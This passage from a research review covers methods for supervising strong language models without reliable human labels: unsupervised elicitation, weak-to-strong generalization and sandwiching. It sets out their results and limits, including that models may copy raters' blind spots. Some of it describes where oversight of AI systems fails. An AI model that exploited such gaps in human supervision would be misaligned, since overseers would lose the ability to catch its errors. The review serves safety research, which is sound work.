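The weight w balances the two parts of the score. Contradictions are simple, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could end with the same label on every item, which is perfectly predictable and useless. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an item, assigns the label that the model gives the highest probability given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck.

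One experiment compared a model's own labels with people's. The researchers chose a task that language models do much better than humans, which was to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs. A model trained on its own labels reached 80%, the same as when trained on true labels. Prompting the model with people's labels, which were only 54% accurate, did not bring out this ability. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on the human figure is about ten points, so the difference is real. But these annotators were close to guessing, so the experiment doesn't show that people's flags are useless when they are mostly right but incomplete.

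The results on other tasks were closer. The table gives accuracy after training on each kind of label.

| Task | Model's own labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 with true labels |
| Is this answer to a trick question true? | 90.9 | 92.0 with true labels |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 with one human label per item |

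In the last row, the test answers were the majority view of four people. The model's own labels therefore predicted a human majority better than single human labels did, but this does not show that the model is right where people are wrong.

Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained without human labels. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so this comparison also measures agreement with an existing standard.

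The method failed on a preference that the model had no way of knowing. The researchers imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, built pairs in which only one poem mentioned the word "sun", and asked the model which poem was better. Its accuracy was no better than chance. A few labels from such a person would have revealed the rule.

This failure shows that a strong model may still depend on people for the concept the developer has in mind, even if it needs no help with particular items. People's labels can supply information about both. Wen and colleagues accept that people have to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

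#### Criticism and follow-up work

Asking for the most predictable set of labels works only if the concept the developer wants is the most prominent one in the data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that standard benchmarks are too easy in this respect. They built harder datasets to test methods that use no labels and methods that train on labelled easy tasks in the hope of generalising to hard ones.

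- Some datasets had a distracting feature. The developer might want to know whether a politician's statement is true, while the statements also differ in political leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning, even when the prompt asked about truth. On mathematics problems, performance also suffered when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions.
- Others were lopsided, such as a set of computer commands in which 99% or even 100% of the training examples were harmless.
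- Another mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no true label. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions.

No method did well reliably. Combining several predictors, or combining labels from easy tasks with unsupervised training, helped only partly. These conditions are normal in supervision, where flaws are often rare, some questions have no agreed answer, and what people believe is a prominent feature of almost any text. A model that learns the concept "what people would believe" will reproduce the annotators' blind spots.

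Canavan and colleagues tested a method that is related to the 2025 method but needs less computation; they did not test the 2025 method itself. In the related method, the model labels the data over several rounds, using its own earlier labels as examples. They report that its labels are about as accurate as the 2025 method's. The related method comes from *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, a follow-up by many of the same people that tried simpler methods on the original datasets. Fabien Roger, one of the original researchers, took part in both projects, so they are not fully independent checks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by a separate team (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei), applied the original method to three sets of moral judgements, an area where reliable answer keys are hard to build.

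### Are weak models a fair substitute for people?

Most of these experiments use a small model as the supervisor. This makes them quick and cheap, but it doesn't test the most important assumption, that a strong model can ignore a person's errors as easily as a small model's. The small model's errors may be much easier to ignore.

Burns and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did, although their training rewarded copying. One explanation is that a large model has no existing concept of what a much smaller model would get wrong. But it has read an enormous amount of human writing, so it may have an excellent concept of what a person would say, mistakes included. Hossain and colleagues' results with panels of AI judges are consistent with this explanation. The errors of strong and weak models were almost uncorrelated,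 so a weak model's errors may look much like random noise to a strong model.

They also worry that their tasks were too familiar. The student's training text contained people's answers to similar questions, which made the knowledge easy to draw out. Knowledge that goes beyond what any person has written might be harder to draw out. However, they found that an image model pretrained without category labels still did far better than the old, weak image classifier that supervised it.

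The weak supervisors had another advantage over untrained people because they were trained on true labels for the task they supervised. Burns and colleagues also kept the two classes roughly balanced. A person who misses 70% of flaws and flags 1% of sound answers makes far more lopsided errors than those supervisors did. The closest case here is the rule for film reviews, where the student failed to correct the label on which the rule was wrong more often.

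People have some advantages over small models as supervisors. They can say that they don't know, explain why they flagged something, and notice that an instruction makes no sense. Some of their misses are oversights, which a student model can average out. Weak-to-strong generalization could therefore still work with human labels despite the objection, but a developer can infer little about what to expect from a crowd from a percentage measured with a small model.

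The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda on cognitive science treats systematic human error as an oversight problem in its own right. People who judge a model's output have limited attention, biases and blind spots, and training on their judgements passes their shared errors on to the model. The agenda proposes to study weighting judgements by the raters' confidence and giving raters help from AI assistants. But assistants such as CriticGPT also report flaws that don't exist, and a person who can't follow algebra can't tell a real algebra mistake from an invented one.

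Researchers can test this directly with people. Burns and colleagues suggest having schoolchildren supervise a strong model, and earlier researchers proposed "sandwiching", in which non-experts supervise a model on tasks that experts can check afterwards. A developer could collect flags from annotators who can't follow algebra, let them mark algebra answers as "unsure", train a flaw detector on the rest, and have an expert measure its recall on the algebra mistakes alone. Overall accuracy would not be enough, because in the 1,000-answer example a detector that misses every algebra mistake can still be right on 86% of answers.
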